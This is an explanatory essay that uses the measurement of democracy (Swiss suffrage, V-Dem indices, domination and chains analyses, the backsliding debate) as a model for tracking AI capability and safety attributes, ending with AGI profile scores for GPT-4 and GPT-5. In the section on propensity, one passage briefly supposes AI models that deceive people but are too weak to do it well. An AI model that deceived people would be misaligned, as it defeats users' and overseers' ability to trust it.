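# Tracking AI capability and safety progress as several attributes that advance at different rates

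## What does it mean for progress to have parts that advance at different rates?

Democracy, general intelligence and safety each have several parts that an observer can judge separately. Democracy includes free elections and voting rights, for instance, and intelligence includes reasoning and long-term memory. The parts rarely improve at the same speed, so a country or a machine can have some of them in full while it still lacks others. Anyone who tracks progress on such a concept has to decide which parts belong to it and how, if at all, to add them up. Political scientists have argued over these decisions for decades while trying to date the arrival of democracy, and people who follow artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same decisions.

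Swiss elections were competitive decades before women could vote in federal ones. Swiss men gained the vote in 1848, when, according to Studer's *Universal Suffrage and Direct Democracy*, the country became the first modern democracy with universal male suffrage. Women had no federal vote until 1971. The change needed the approval of male voters, two thirds of whom rejected it in a 1959 referendum and two thirds of whom accepted it in February 1971. Doorenspleet's *Reassessing the Three Waves of Democratization* (2000) counts Switzerland among the competitive systems of the 1920s and the 1950s that fell short of democracy only because women could not vote.

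Sources disagree about when Switzerland became a democracy. Doorenspleet's dataset classifies it as authoritarian until 1971, using that word for any regime that lacks either competition or broad suffrage. Our World in Data, a publisher of long-run statistics, classifies Switzerland as an electoral democracy from the mid-nineteenth century onward, while noting that women could not vote. The political scientist Samuel Huntington, whose account of democratization Doorenspleet was criticising, gives both answers within a few pages of the same book. A stricter standard could put the date at 1990, when women in the half-canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden gained full political rights (Kern, 2022), or at 1991, when 18-to-20-year-olds first voted (Swissinfo).

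Everyone here agrees on the facts of Swiss history, including who could vote in 1950, but they would date the start of Swiss democracy more than a century apart.

### Concepts, attributes, indicators and indices

A *concept* is the general idea whose progress someone wants to track, in this case democracy. An *attribute* is a separable part of the concept, such as broad suffrage or competition for office. An *indicator* is something observable that people use to measure an attribute.

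Even for suffrage, which looks easy to observe, different judgments about what counts as evidence and how much exclusion to tolerate lead to dates for American democracy that are 45 years apart. Our World in Data's indicator *Women's universal right to vote* (2026) is 1 if virtually all women in a country may vote in national elections and 0 otherwise. The coding is based on the law and leaves out informal obstacles. *A Lexical Index of Electoral Democracy* (Skaaning, Gerring and Bartusevičius, 2015) applies the same rule to men, so it disregards the informal barriers to voting in the American South before 1965. Doorenspleet records the poll taxes and literacy tests that kept almost all Black Americans from voting, but judges the excluded tenth of the population small enough to treat as an exception and dates American democracy to 1920. Huntington at one point dates it to 1965.

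Turnout would be a worse choice, because in figures that Doorenspleet quotes from the early 1970s, Albania, North Korea and the Soviet Union had some of the highest electoral participation in the world. Competition is even harder to measure, because nobody can observe directly whether an incumbent could have lost. In *The rise of electoral democracy*, Herre, Ortiz-Ospina and Rodés-Guirao (2026) count the countries where an election has changed the government within the previous twelve years. They acknowledge the weakness of this measure, citing Japan, where the Liberal Democratic Party has governed almost without a break for seventy years. They attribute this to the party's popularity and a divided opposition rather than fraud.

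An *index* is one number computed from several indicators or attributes by a stated rule. A *profile* lists the separate scores for every attribute. The intergovernmental organisation International IDEA prefers profiles. It reports the core attributes of democracy as separate values and never combines them into one, as a member of its staff explains in The Loop's *How to measure democracy*. An index is more convenient, but its users can easily forget what went into it. On the widely used Polity III scale, from −10 to +10, apartheid South Africa scored 5 and the French Fifth Republic 6. Doorenspleet attributes the near-tie to the index leaving out suffrage. *Women's Suffrage in the Measurement of Democracy* describes the same mismatch in several well-known studies, which include all adults when they define democracy but only men when they measure it. This changes the dates of transition and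 the conclusions about what causes democratization.

### How the parts can relate to the whole

People who agree on the attributes and on every score can still disagree about when a concept is met, because attributes can relate to it in different ways.

Each attribute may be *necessary*, so that strength in the others can't make up for its absence. Boix, Miller and Rosato, in *A Complete Dataset of Political Regimes, 1800-2007*, count a country as a democracy only if it has free and fair elections, an executive answerable to voters or to a legislature, and a majority of adult men with the right to vote. Treating an attribute as necessary still leaves its threshold to be chosen. Boix and colleagues date British democracy to 1885, after the reform that gave most men the vote, while Doorenspleet, who allows the exclusion of less than a fifth of the population, dates it to 1928. Boix and colleagues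 concede that any threshold is somewhat arbitrary. They chose a low one partly because requiring full male suffrage would have left only a handful of democracies to study before the First World War.

Attributes may instead be *partly substitutable*, so that strength in one makes up for some weakness in another. *Compensability* is the degree to which a high score on one attribute can offset a low score on another. It is high when scores are averaged and absent when every attribute is a necessary condition.

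The concept may instead be a *family resemblance*, a term from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. No single attribute is required, and a case belongs if it has enough of them. Two cases that belong may therefore share few attributes, or none if any two out of four are enough.

An invented country makes the difference visible. Its three attributes carry scores from 0 to 100, and 70 is the bar throughout.

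| Year | Competition | Suffrage | Civil liberties | Average | Attributes at 70 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 50 | 20 | 30 | 33 | 0 |
| 1920 | 80 | 40 | 70 | 63 | 2 |
| 1940 | 90 | 40 | 70 | 67 | 2 |
| 1960 | 100 | 40 | 80 | 73 | 2 |
| 1980 | 100 | 90 | 90 | 93 | 3 |
| 2000 | 100 | 90 | 50 | 80 | 2 |

If any two attributes are enough, the country becomes a democracy in 1920. If the average has to reach 70, it becomes one in 1960, with suffrage unchanged since 1920. If every attribute is necessary, it becomes one in 1980. Civil liberties collapse by 2000, so the country stops being a democracy if every attribute is necessary. It remains one under the other two rules, although the average falls from 93 to 80.

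Because no score can exceed 100, there is a limit to how much high scores can offset a low one in the average. Two perfect scores and a zero average 67, just under the bar. A low score lowers the geometric mean (the cube root of the three scores multiplied together) more than it lowers the plain average. For 1960, the geometric mean is 68 and the plain average is 73, so under the geometric mean the country doesn't reach the bar until 1980.

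The right relation depends on how the attributes work together in the world, which no formula can settle. The case for necessity is strongest where one attribute is worthless without another. Skaaning and colleagues argue that suffrage means nothing until elections are competitive, and that North Korea would hardly become less democratic if it took the vote away from some classes of citizen. Boix and colleagues object to simple sums on similar grounds, because adding the parts ignores how they reinforce one another. But their approach is crude. A yes-or-no rule with a demanding suffrage condition puts Switzerland in 1950 in the same category as a state that has never held an election. Where an institution can do a job in several different ways, substitution or family resemblance seems a better description, and International IDEA cites the variety of institutional forms as a reason for keeping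 its attributes separate.

### Different speeds, dependence and reversal

Two attributes can advance at different rates without being independent. If suffrage always rose by exactly half as much as competition, their rates would differ, but anyone who knew the change in one could calculate the change in the other. Attributes are independent when knowing how one changed doesn't help predict how the other changed, which is a much stronger claim than that their rates differ.

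Switzerland's delay in granting women the vote shows that attributes advancing at different rates can still affect each other. *Explaining a Paradox of Democracy* (2017) studies the referenda in which Swiss men voted on women's suffrage, comparing places with stronger and weaker local direct democracy. The results are consistent with two opposing effects. Direct democracy made men more eager to enfranchise women, but it also gave them more to lose by doing so. Under some conditions the second effect was stronger, and direct democracy, in which Switzerland was unusually advanced, held back women's suffrage, in which it was late.

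Connections of this sort can also change over time. Doorenspleet treats competition and inclusion as two quite independent dimensions. In her data for the early twentieth century, the share of countries with competitive systems is much larger than the share with both competition and broad suffrage, but from 1973 onward the two shares are the same. Two researchers who examined the regimes of 1985 dropped suffrage from their scale because it added almost nothing. That was reasonable for 1985, but the shortened scale would have hidden the exclusion of women if they had applied it to 1920.

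Lagging also differs from going backwards. Swiss suffrage stood still at the federal level for over a century, but it did not shrink. The number of electoral democracies, by contrast, did go backwards, falling from 130 in 2015 to 117 in 2025, according to Herre and colleagues. Some apparent reversals only reflect a growing denominator. Between 1957 and 1972, on Doorenspleet's count, the number of democracies grew from 30 to 37 while their share of the world's states dropped from 32 percent to about 27, because decolonisation had raised the number of states from 93 to 137. A fall in one attribute can also appear as a fall in another. The number of countries with universal voting rights in practice has declined recently, yet according to Herre and colleagues no country restricted the formal right to vote. The number fell because some countries stopped having elected parliaments and governments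 for people to vote for.

### Parts, causes and consequences

Some things correlate with a concept without being part of it. National income correlates with democracy in every period that Boix and colleagues examine, and they treat it as a possible cause. Kern links women's suffrage in Switzerland to better education and fewer weddings, which would be consequences of suffrage. A country with rich, well-educated citizens but no elections has made no progress on democracy by any of these authors' definitions.

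One reason to keep a definition narrow is that whatever goes into the concept can no longer serve as independent evidence about its causes or effects. Boix and colleagues recount that earlier work found civil wars broke out most often in countries with middling Polity scores. A later researcher argued that this pattern arose because the index itself included political violence, which would mean the earlier work had partly correlated violence with violence. For AI, computing power is a cause of progress and company revenue is a consequence, and neither is part of what a system can do. Likewise, the size of a safety team is at most a cause of safety.

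### The same vocabulary applied to AI

*AI capability* is what a system can do under stated conditions, such as the tools and computing time it has and the skill of the person instructing it. Capability has many attributes, including reasoning, memory and software use.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark score is therefore an indicator, and people can disagree about which attribute it indicates, just as they can disagree about which attribute of democracy voter turnout indicates.

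An AI system's *time horizon* is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. A 50 percent time horizon of one hour means that the system succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however long the system itself takes.

*AI safety* is the extent to which people can build and use AI systems without serious harm. It includes how the system behaves, the safeguards around it, and people's ability to notice and stop what goes wrong, so it is at least as composite as capability.

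*Propensity* is what a system tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. A model may be able to write working malicious code but decline every request for it. People also commonly mistake a lack of ability for a lack of propensity. A weak model that never deceives anyone may just be bad at deception, in which case its record is little evidence of how a stronger successor will behave.

The dispute over *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly AI with the breadth of human ability, follows the same pattern as the Swiss one. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against five families of definition. Definitions based on task performance could support the claim. Three other families did not, including one based on a psychological profile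 of separate abilities. That profile was "jagged", with strong knowledge and very poor long-term memory storage. The economic family could not settle the claim without evidence that AI was replacing labour. One author chose the definitions and did all the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual results are weak evidence about newer systems. But the wording of the definitions is enough to show that they measure different things.

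"AI is halfway there" could mean several things. An average of 50 may come from a system that scores 50 on all three attributes, or from one that scores 75 on two and zero on the third. If each attribute is necessary, how far the uneven system still has to go depends entirely on the attribute at zero, and the average doesn't help estimate that distance. There may also be no single halfway point. *Theoretical Geometry, Critical Theory, and Concept Spaces in IR* (Sjoberg and Knudson, 2015) mapped countries by their scores on many aspects of democracy and found that mature democracies formed one connected cluster, while more authoritarian countries fell into several distinct groups. The exercise was exploratory, but it fits the table above, where there are more ways for a country to fall short of the bar than to clear it.

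"Safety is keeping up" has all these ambiguities for both safety and capability, and adds one more. It may mean that safety is improving as fast as capability, which assumes they can be measured in a common unit, or only that safety is adequate for the systems that exist now. Both claims can be false while an average of safety scores rises, for instance if refusals of dangerous requests improve but people's ability to oversee the system does not. Such phrases already affect decisions. Aguilera Briones points to regulatory triggers and contractual rights that depend on whether AGI has arrived, and whoever defines AGI has a large say in when they take effect.

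## How do researchers measure democratisation when its parts change at different times?

Many datasets on democracy start from a list of eight institutional guarantees in *Polyarchy* (1971), by the American political scientist Robert Dahl. Dahl kept the word "democracy" for an ideal and called its imperfect real-world version *polyarchy*. In a polyarchy, people can form organisations, speak freely, vote and stand for office. Politicians can compete for support, and voters have more than one source of information. Elections are free and fair, and government policy depends on their results. Dahl arranged these guarantees along two dimensions, contestation (how openly people can oppose the government) and participation (how many of them may take part). He expected polyarchies to survive more often where competition was in place before the electorate expanded.

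Gerardo Munck and Jay Verkuilen's *Conceptualizing and Measuring Democracy* (2002) describes three tasks in turning such a list into data. Conceptualization means deciding which attributes belong to the concept, measurement means choosing indicators and scoring them, and aggregation means deciding whether and how to combine the scores. Good work on a later task can't repair a mistake in an earlier one. Polity III left out suffrage, for example, and careful scoring or weighting couldn't have fixed that. International IDEA's *The Global State of Democracy Indices Methodology* (2026) groups indicators into subcomponents, subattributes and attributes, but doesn't combine the attributes into a single score. Researchers who do combine them risk losing track of which attribute changed when.

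### From expert ratings to one number

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg, does all three tasks in unusual detail. Its Electoral Democracy Index condenses Dahl's guarantees into five components: elected officials, clean elections, freedom of association, suffrage, and freedom of expression, which includes alternative sources of information. Most components have several indicators. V-Dem (2026) lists eight for clean elections, including vote buying, government intimidation and the quality of the voter registry.

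V-Dem typically has five or more experts rate a country on each indicator, mostly on a scale from 0 to 4. One expert may give a 3 where another would give a 2, so the experts also rate hypothetical countries, and some of them rate several real ones. A statistical model uses these overlapping ratings to estimate how strict each expert is. The model produces a best estimate with an upper and a lower bound, as Our World in Data's *The ‘Varieties of Democracy’ data* explains. V-Dem then combines the indicators into component scores using factor analysis, a technique for extracting what several indicators have in common.

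The indicators within a component don't all move together either. V-Dem reports the share of each indicator's variance that is unique to it. Within freedom of association, that share is 0.02 for the autonomy of opposition parties but 0.45 for the repression of civil society organisations. Within clean elections, it is 0.64 for electoral violence. A country's elections can become more honest without becoming much more peaceful, and some of that difference would be lost in the component score.

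The index is the mean of a weighted average and a product, both computed from the five components, which run from 0 to 1. In the formula that Our World in Data reproduces, clean elections and freedom of association each have a weight of one quarter, and elected officials and suffrage each have one eighth. The weights have to sum to one, which leaves a quarter for freedom of expression. V-Dem's outline of March 2026 describes the same two halves and five components but omits the weights. Compensability is high in the average but low in the product, because a single score near zero brings the whole product close to zero. V-Dem says it uses both as a compromise between these two views of democracy.

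Four invented countries show how this works.

| Country's scores | Weighted average | Product | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean elections 0.2, the rest 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Suffrage 0.2, the rest 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| All five at 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Suffrage 0.5, the rest 1.0 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.72 |

The first and third countries have the same index, but the first has badly flawed elections in an otherwise free society, while the third is middling at everything. If the first country raised its clean elections score by 0.1, its index would rise by about 0.045. The same improvement in freedom of association would add only 0.02. In the third country, either improvement would add about 0.025.

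The two countries differ only in which component is weak. Their products are identical, so the lower weight on suffrage matters only through the average.

The fourth country has every attribute of democracy except women's suffrage, roughly like Switzerland before 1971. The index scores it 0.72. This avoids a dispute over where to set the threshold for democracy, but researchers can still dispute the formula, because no observation can show that a country without women's suffrage is 72 percent democratic.

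### Which attribute rises first?

An index gives the overall level of democracy in each year, but researchers need the separate scores to find out which attribute tends to rise first.

Standard statistical methods for data covering many countries over many years handle this question badly. Lindenfors, Jansson and colleagues (2015), in *Investigating Sequences in Ordinal Data*, point out that such methods usually need a fixed delay between a change in one variable and its effect on another, such as two or five years. There is rarely a reason to expect the same delay everywhere. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, gains in free discussion and organisation led to universal suffrage in many countries only after a long struggle. In the later twentieth century, more open public debate usually brought full suffrage almost at once, at least where democratisation succeeded.

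Their alternative, adapted from evolutionary biology, doesn't depend on how long changes took. Its later form is called domination analysis. It compares ratings on ordinal scales, where a higher number means more but the steps need not be equal, to find which of two attributes is usually ahead. Here is an invented country with two attributes rated from 0 to 4.

| Years | Voting rights | Clean elections | Which is higher |
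|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1954 | 1 | 1 | Equal |
| 1955–1956 | 3 | 1 | Voting rights |
| 1957–1969 | 4 | 1 | Voting rights |
| 1970 | 4 | 3 | Voting rights |
| 1971–2000 | 4 | 4 | Equal |

The analyst first merges consecutive years with the same pair of scores into one *state*, which reduces the table's 51 years to five states for this country. The analyst then counts the states in which each attribute is higher. Voting rights are higher in three of the five, or 60 percent, and clean elections in none. An attribute *dominates* the other if it is higher in more than half of the states. In a period when both are generally rising, the analyst concludes that the dominant attribute usually reached high values earlier.

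Merging the years changes the result. Voting rights are ahead in only 16 of the 51 individual years, because the country spent three decades at the top of both scales. Counting by year would make this stable period outweigh the transition that the analyst wants to study.

With real data, the analyst pools the states of many countries and repeats the comparison for every pair of attributes. If C dominates both A and B, and A dominates B, the order is C, A, B. This order doesn't establish that C caused anything.

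The method depends heavily on the two scales being comparable. If the experts had rated clean elections one point higher in every row of the table, except where the score was already at the maximum, the scores would be 2, 2, 2, 4 and 4. The last two rows would merge into one state, leaving four, and voting rights would be higher in exactly half of them. Voting rights would therefore no longer dominate, although the country's history would be the same. Lindenfors and colleagues raise this problem, asking how a 2 for freedom of expression compares with a 2 for alternative sources of information.

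*Sequential Requisites Analysis* (Lindenfors, Krusell and Lindberg, 2016) describes a related technique for finding stricter relationships. For each level of one attribute, it finds the lowest level of every other attribute that has ever occurred alongside it. If no country has ever scored 3 on clean elections with less than 2 on free association, then a 2 on free association looks like a requisite for a 3 on clean elections. This is closer to what people mean when they say that one reform depends on another, but a single misrated country can hide a real requisite.

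### The order of reforms

*The Institutional Order of Liberalization* (Edgell, Boese and colleagues, 2021) applied domination analysis to 371 episodes of liberalization in autocracies between 1900 and 2019. These come from a larger dataset that, according to *Episodes of regime transformation* (Maerz, Edgell and colleagues), covers 680 episodes of movement towards or away from democracy. A liberalization episode begins when a country's Electoral Democracy Index rises by at least 0.01 in a year, and it counts only if the total rise reaches 0.10. It ends after five years without change, after a substantial fall, or when the country returns to closed autocracy.

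Because the study selects episodes by the index, its sample leans towards countries where several attributes improved together, and it may miss some of the most lopsided cases. For example, if a country scores 0.2 on all five components and then raises clean elections alone to 0.9, its index goes up by about 0.09 under V-Dem's formula, just short of what an episode requires.

Of the 371 episodes, 145 ended in a transition to democracy. Another 123 reversed, 87 stabilised as authoritarian regimes that held elections, and 16 reached the level of a democracy but fell back before holding an election at that level.

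Edgell and colleagues used 24 indicators from four of the five components, leaving out elected officials because that component varied too little within countries. These indicators make 276 pairs. Each indicator's score is the number of others that dominated it minus the number it dominated. Scores can range from −23 to 23, and a low score means early development.

Multiparty elections, suffrage and the development of political parties tended to come early. Cleaner voting, with less vote buying and fewer other irregularities, came late, as did an end to the harassment of journalists. This order fits the common observation that a government can legalise opposition parties by decree but takes longer to stop local officials from buying votes. It is also consistent with autocrats first conceding the reforms that threaten them least. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations and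 explicitly makes no claims about the autocrats' motives.

The order was nearly the same whether or not the country became a democracy. When Edgell and colleagues regressed the scores from failed episodes on those from successful ones, the slope was 0.94, and the scores from successful episodes accounted for 85 percent of the variation in those from failed ones.

The largest exception was the capacity of the electoral management body, the agency that runs elections. In failed episodes, 14 other indicators dominated it and it dominated none. In successful episodes, five dominated it and it dominated three. Competent election administration seems to develop earlier in episodes that lead to democracy.

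This finding calls for caution because one of 24 indicators always has to deviate the most, and Edgell and colleagues present theirs as a candidate for further testing. The gap was also much smaller for regimes that settled into electoral authoritarianism than for those that reversed course. Early investment in running elections well therefore doesn't clearly distinguish future democracies from stable autocracies that hold elections. In an earlier working-paper version, *Establishing Pathways to Democracy Using Domination Analysis* (2020), Edgell, Boese and colleagues described the sequences as different "in key respects" for failed and successful episodes, whereas the published article stresses how few differences there are.

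Edgell and colleagues leave open two interpretations, both compatible with the data. The order of reforms may hardly matter, and outside forces, such as the economy or war, may determine the outcome. Or small differences in order may have large effects, as they sometimes do in evolution.

### The order of decline

Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues (2022), in *Institutional Order in Episodes of Autocratization*, applied the method to democracies in decline, studying 69 episodes between 1900 and 2021. They sorted 31 variables into three kinds of government accountability. *Horizontal* accountability comes from courts and legislatures, *diagonal* accountability from the media and civil society, and *vertical* accountability from voters and parties, mainly through elections.

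They started from the political scientist Juan Linz's account of how democracies break down, which they condense into three stages. Anti-democratic movements and the reaction to them erode civil liberties and press freedom, then the executive gathers power, and finally democratic institutions collapse. In that sequence, diagonal accountability would decline first, but in the data horizontal accountability tended to decline first, followed by diagonal and then vertical.

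The finding that elections come last is firmer than the order of the other two, which varies with circumstances. In countries with long democratic experience, the media and civil society tend to weaken early. As with liberalization, the sequence was much the same whatever the outcome. But episodes that began with a weakening of executive oversight, the legislature's power to investigate, or the electoral management body's autonomy typically ended in breakdown.

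Anyone watching only elections would therefore notice a democratic decline late. This is probably the most practical finding in this line of work, since elections are the easiest attribute for outsiders to observe.

Comparing levels would, to some extent, make democracies appear to break down in the reverse of the order in which they were built, with checks on the executive developing last and weakening first, whether or not they do. If courts never became as strong as elections, they score lower throughout both democratisation and decline. An analyst will read the lower scores as "late to rise" in the first period and "early to fall" in the second, when both may reflect the same permanent gap.

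The list of episodes also differs between versions of the study. *How Autocratization Unfolds* (Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2025), a later version, counts 63 episodes from 1900 to 2022, six fewer than the earlier version, even though it covers one more year.

### The order within a single country

*Chains in episodes of democratization* (Morrison, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2026) raises a more basic objection. Domination analysis pools every episode before working out an order, so the result can't show the sequence in which institutions changed in any one country.

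Three invented countries show how far apart these can be. Each reforms four institutions, one after another.

| Country | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Suffrage | Parties | Press | Courts |
| B | Parties | Suffrage | Courts | Press |
| C | Parties | Press | Suffrage | Courts |

For simplicity, we count countries instead of states. Parties come before suffrage in two of the three countries, suffrage comes before the press in two, and the press comes before the courts in two. All three countries agree on the order of every other pair. The overall order is therefore parties, suffrage, press, courts, although none of the three countries followed it.

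Their alternative, Analysis of Chains, first examines each episode separately. It measures how much each indicator has changed since the year before the episode began, which removes the problem of attributes that were already high, and it drops indicators that never changed. It then compares every pair of indicators and draws a link from one to the other if the first has improved more in at least 51 percent of the episode's years. A *chain* is a series of three or more indicators in which every earlier one has a link to every later one. Morrison and colleagues look for patterns across episodes only after finding the chains in each one.

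Bahrain's failed liberalization of 2000 to 2003 is a worked example. Media criticism of the government improved by one point in the first year and two more halfway through. Censorship eased by one point in the second year and another halfway through. Civil society organisations gained one point of freedom, only in the second half. These changes form a chain of three, from media criticism to censorship to civil society. The program found eight chains in Bahrain, all starting with freedom of expression. Across all countries, an average of only 16 percent of chains start that way, so a prediction for Bahrain based only on the general pattern would have been wrong.

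The full study covers 377 episodes between 1900 and 2021 and uses 47 indicators in seven groups. Freedom of association came first in 31 percent of chains on average, though only 13 percent of the indicators belong to that group. Clean elections came first in 23 percent, compared with an expected 17 percent, and suffrage in 19 percent, compared with an expected 2 percent. Constraints from courts and legislatures tended to appear later in the chains.

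This agrees fairly well with the earlier finding that parties and suffrage come early, even though the method is different. But the tendency is weak. The program found 3,031 distinct chains, and the ten most common together made up 12 percent of the total, so even the most common orders are rare.

One problem with the method is that a chain mixes how early an indicator changed with how much it changed. A single law can take suffrage from nothing to universal, so its strong result may partly reflect the size of the change. The episodes are also short, which leaves little data for ordering up to seven institutions. The 377 episodes contain 1,553 country-years, about four years each, and in a four-year episode "at least 51 percent of the years" means at least three years.

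Which part of democracy appears to change first also depends on how researchers group the indicators. *Chains in Episodes of Democratization*, the working-paper version by Morrison, Lundstedt and colleagues (2023), sorted 36 indicators into three groups and counted suffrage under elections. Elections came first in 59 percent of chains, and the paper's main conclusion was that elections usually lead. In the 2026 article, elections and suffrage together come first in 42 percent, and freedom of association is the largest single group. The countries' histories were the same, so the difference comes from how the indicators were selected and sorted.

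This weakens the working paper's test of the older theories that motivated it. Guillermo O'Donnell and Philippe Schmitter, writing about Latin America and southern Europe, described individual rights allowing civil society to revive, followed by elections. Staffan Lindberg, writing about Africa, argued that elections come first, even if flawed, and that repeating them brings the other reforms. In the 2023 version, only 1 percent of chains followed O'Donnell and Schmitter's order, compared with about 8 percent expected by chance, while 68 percent fitted Lindberg's. The later article finds some support for both theories.

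Neither version found much connection between the order of reforms and success. That result has held across two methods and several sets of indicators, which makes it the most stable finding in this literature, and it counts against theories like Dahl's. But the studies aren't independent of one another. Lindberg is an author of nearly all of them, including the one that supports his own theory, and they all use V-Dem's expert ratings, so a systematic error in those ratings would affect every study of sequence.

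### Is the recent decline real?

Critics have made exactly that charge about the past decade. V-Dem reports that between 2015 and 2025 more countries fell than rose on its various democracy indices. According to Democracy Without Borders, V-Dem's 2026 report puts 74 percent of the world's population in autocracies. (India counts as one of them, and with more than a sixth of humanity it has a large effect on that figure.)

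Andrew Little and Anne Meng questioned this picture in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They gathered indicators that need little judgment to score, such as how well incumbents do in elections, and found little evidence of a global decline over the previous decade. They suggested two possible reasons for the mismatch. Experts may have become more pessimistic, perhaps influenced by news about democratic decline, or leaders may have moved to subtler methods that don't show up in election results. Little and Meng did not rule out a real decline through these subtler methods, but argued that the existing evidence didn't establish one.

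Carl Henrik Knutsen and other V-Dem researchers replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that the supposedly objective indicators cover only a narrow part of democracy and take judgment to construct. They also argued that V-Dem's data show little sign of experts growing harsher over time. V-Dem notes that a considerable drop in a country's rating typically means several experts independently judged that something had got worse.

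Agreement between experts protects well against one eccentric rater, but less well against a change of mood that affects all of them, since people who read the same news can make the same mistake without consulting each other. Ratings of hypothetical countries would help more if experts judged the same descriptions again years later, because the descriptions would not have changed.

Research on the order of decline is relevant to this dispute but doesn't settle it. If checks by courts, legislatures and the media usually weaken before elections do, the early stages of a real decline would appear in expert ratings but not in election results, which is the pattern Little and Meng found. But experts would produce the same pattern if they shared a pessimistic bias, because it could most affect their ratings of attributes like judicial independence, which can't be checked against a count. The evidence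 that those attributes decline first also comes from the same experts. Analysing older episodes separately would help, since their outcomes are known and today's pessimism has less effect on how experts rate them.

### What these methods would need from AI

Everything above depends on having many cases. The chains study draws its 377 episodes from 202 countries, so some countries must have liberalized more than once. The cases also include failures, without which researchers could not have tested whether the order of reforms affects the outcome.

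AI models are much less independent of one another than countries such as Bahrain and Brazil. Countries imitate their neighbours to some degree, but AI developers build each new model on what they learned from the last one, copy competitors' methods and train on overlapping data. If fifty models all learn to write software before they can remember last week's conversation, the pattern could reflect a general law, or it could reflect what the industry chose to work on, in which case the fifty models would count as only one observation. There is also no set of completed and failed attempts at general intelligence to compare, so an analyst could describe the order in which abilities have improved so far but couldn't check whether a different order leads to a different outcome.

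A second difficulty is making the scales comparable. A model that scores 60 percent on a mathematics benchmark and 40 percent on a memory benchmark isn't necessarily better at mathematics than at memory, because the designers of each test chose how hard to make it. As with the voting table, shifting one scale by a step can remove the result. Experts could rate AI systems on common levels from 0 to 4, say from no ability to expert human performance. That would bring back the problem of drifting standards, possibly in the other direction, with raters becoming stricter as systems improve.

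Lindenfors and colleagues warn that their results will be misleading if the data systematically miss one part of a transition. AI benchmark data also have such gaps, because developers and testers tend to stop using a benchmark once the best models are close to full marks, and seldom run old models on new tests. The data therefore often lack the early stages of newer attributes and the late stages of older ones.

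Some of these methods carry over to AI. Analysis of Chains works on each case separately, so in principle it can describe a single history if somebody has scored the attributes on suitable scales throughout. The result would be a chronology, and nobody could say whether it was typical. Requisites analysis is useful in a more limited way, since one clear counterexample can refute a supposed requisite. For example, if the jagged profile that Aguilera Briones described is accurate, a system can have strong knowledge without good long-term memory storage.

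## Which attributes of AI capability are measured, and what profiles do they show?

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, scored two OpenAI language models, GPT-4 and GPT-5, and found that they had good general knowledge but no appreciable long-term memory storage. They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They based their list of such an adult's abilities on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of factor analysis of human test results. The theory groups narrow abilities, such as induction or spatial scanning, under a smaller number of broad ones. Hendrycks and colleagues call it the most empirically validated model of human intelligence, though they also refer readers to its critics. Their co-author Kevin McGrew has written several of the standard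 accounts of the theory.

They adapted the theory into ten domains, each worth up to 10 points out of 100.

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 | +1 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, English usage | 6 | 10 | +4 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 | +6 |
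| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 | +7 |
| Working memory | Holding and manipulating information in the moment | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Drawing on stored knowledge fluently and accurately | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 | +4 |
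| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 | +6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** | **+30** |

The total score more than doubled, while the scores for memory storage, memory retrieval and speed didn't change. Ten of the 30 extra points came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero because it couldn't process images or sound. So a third of the rise came from adding new kinds of input and output rather than from improving at something the older model could already do.

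### What an unchanged score can hide

Both models score zero on every part of memory storage, which includes remembering the gist of last weekend's film and applying a format agreed earlier in the week. Each scores 4 on retrieval, with 4 of the 6 points for fluency and none of the 4 points for avoiding hallucinations, which are invented answers presented as fact.

Speed has ten parts worth one point each, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 both get their points for reading, writing and simple arithmetic. GPT-4 couldn't attempt many of the remaining tests because they need images, sound or a mouse pointer. GPT-5 can handle some of these, but too slowly to earn another point.

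An improvement can also count toward the score for a different attribute. GPT-5 handles long documents better, but both models have full marks for working memory with text, so the improvement appears in its reading score instead.

The scores are also less exact than they look. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than a fixed dataset, and people grade the results. This makes it harder for developers to train a model for the test, but two careful graders could arrive at different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that equal weighting is one choice among many. They also warn that a system could score 90 overall but zero on memory storage, and be crippled by a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

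In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the table does not show whether newer models have the same gaps.

### A different ten

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, also lists ten attributes, which it calls "faculties". It draws on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues relied on one theory of human test scores. Eight of the faculties are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

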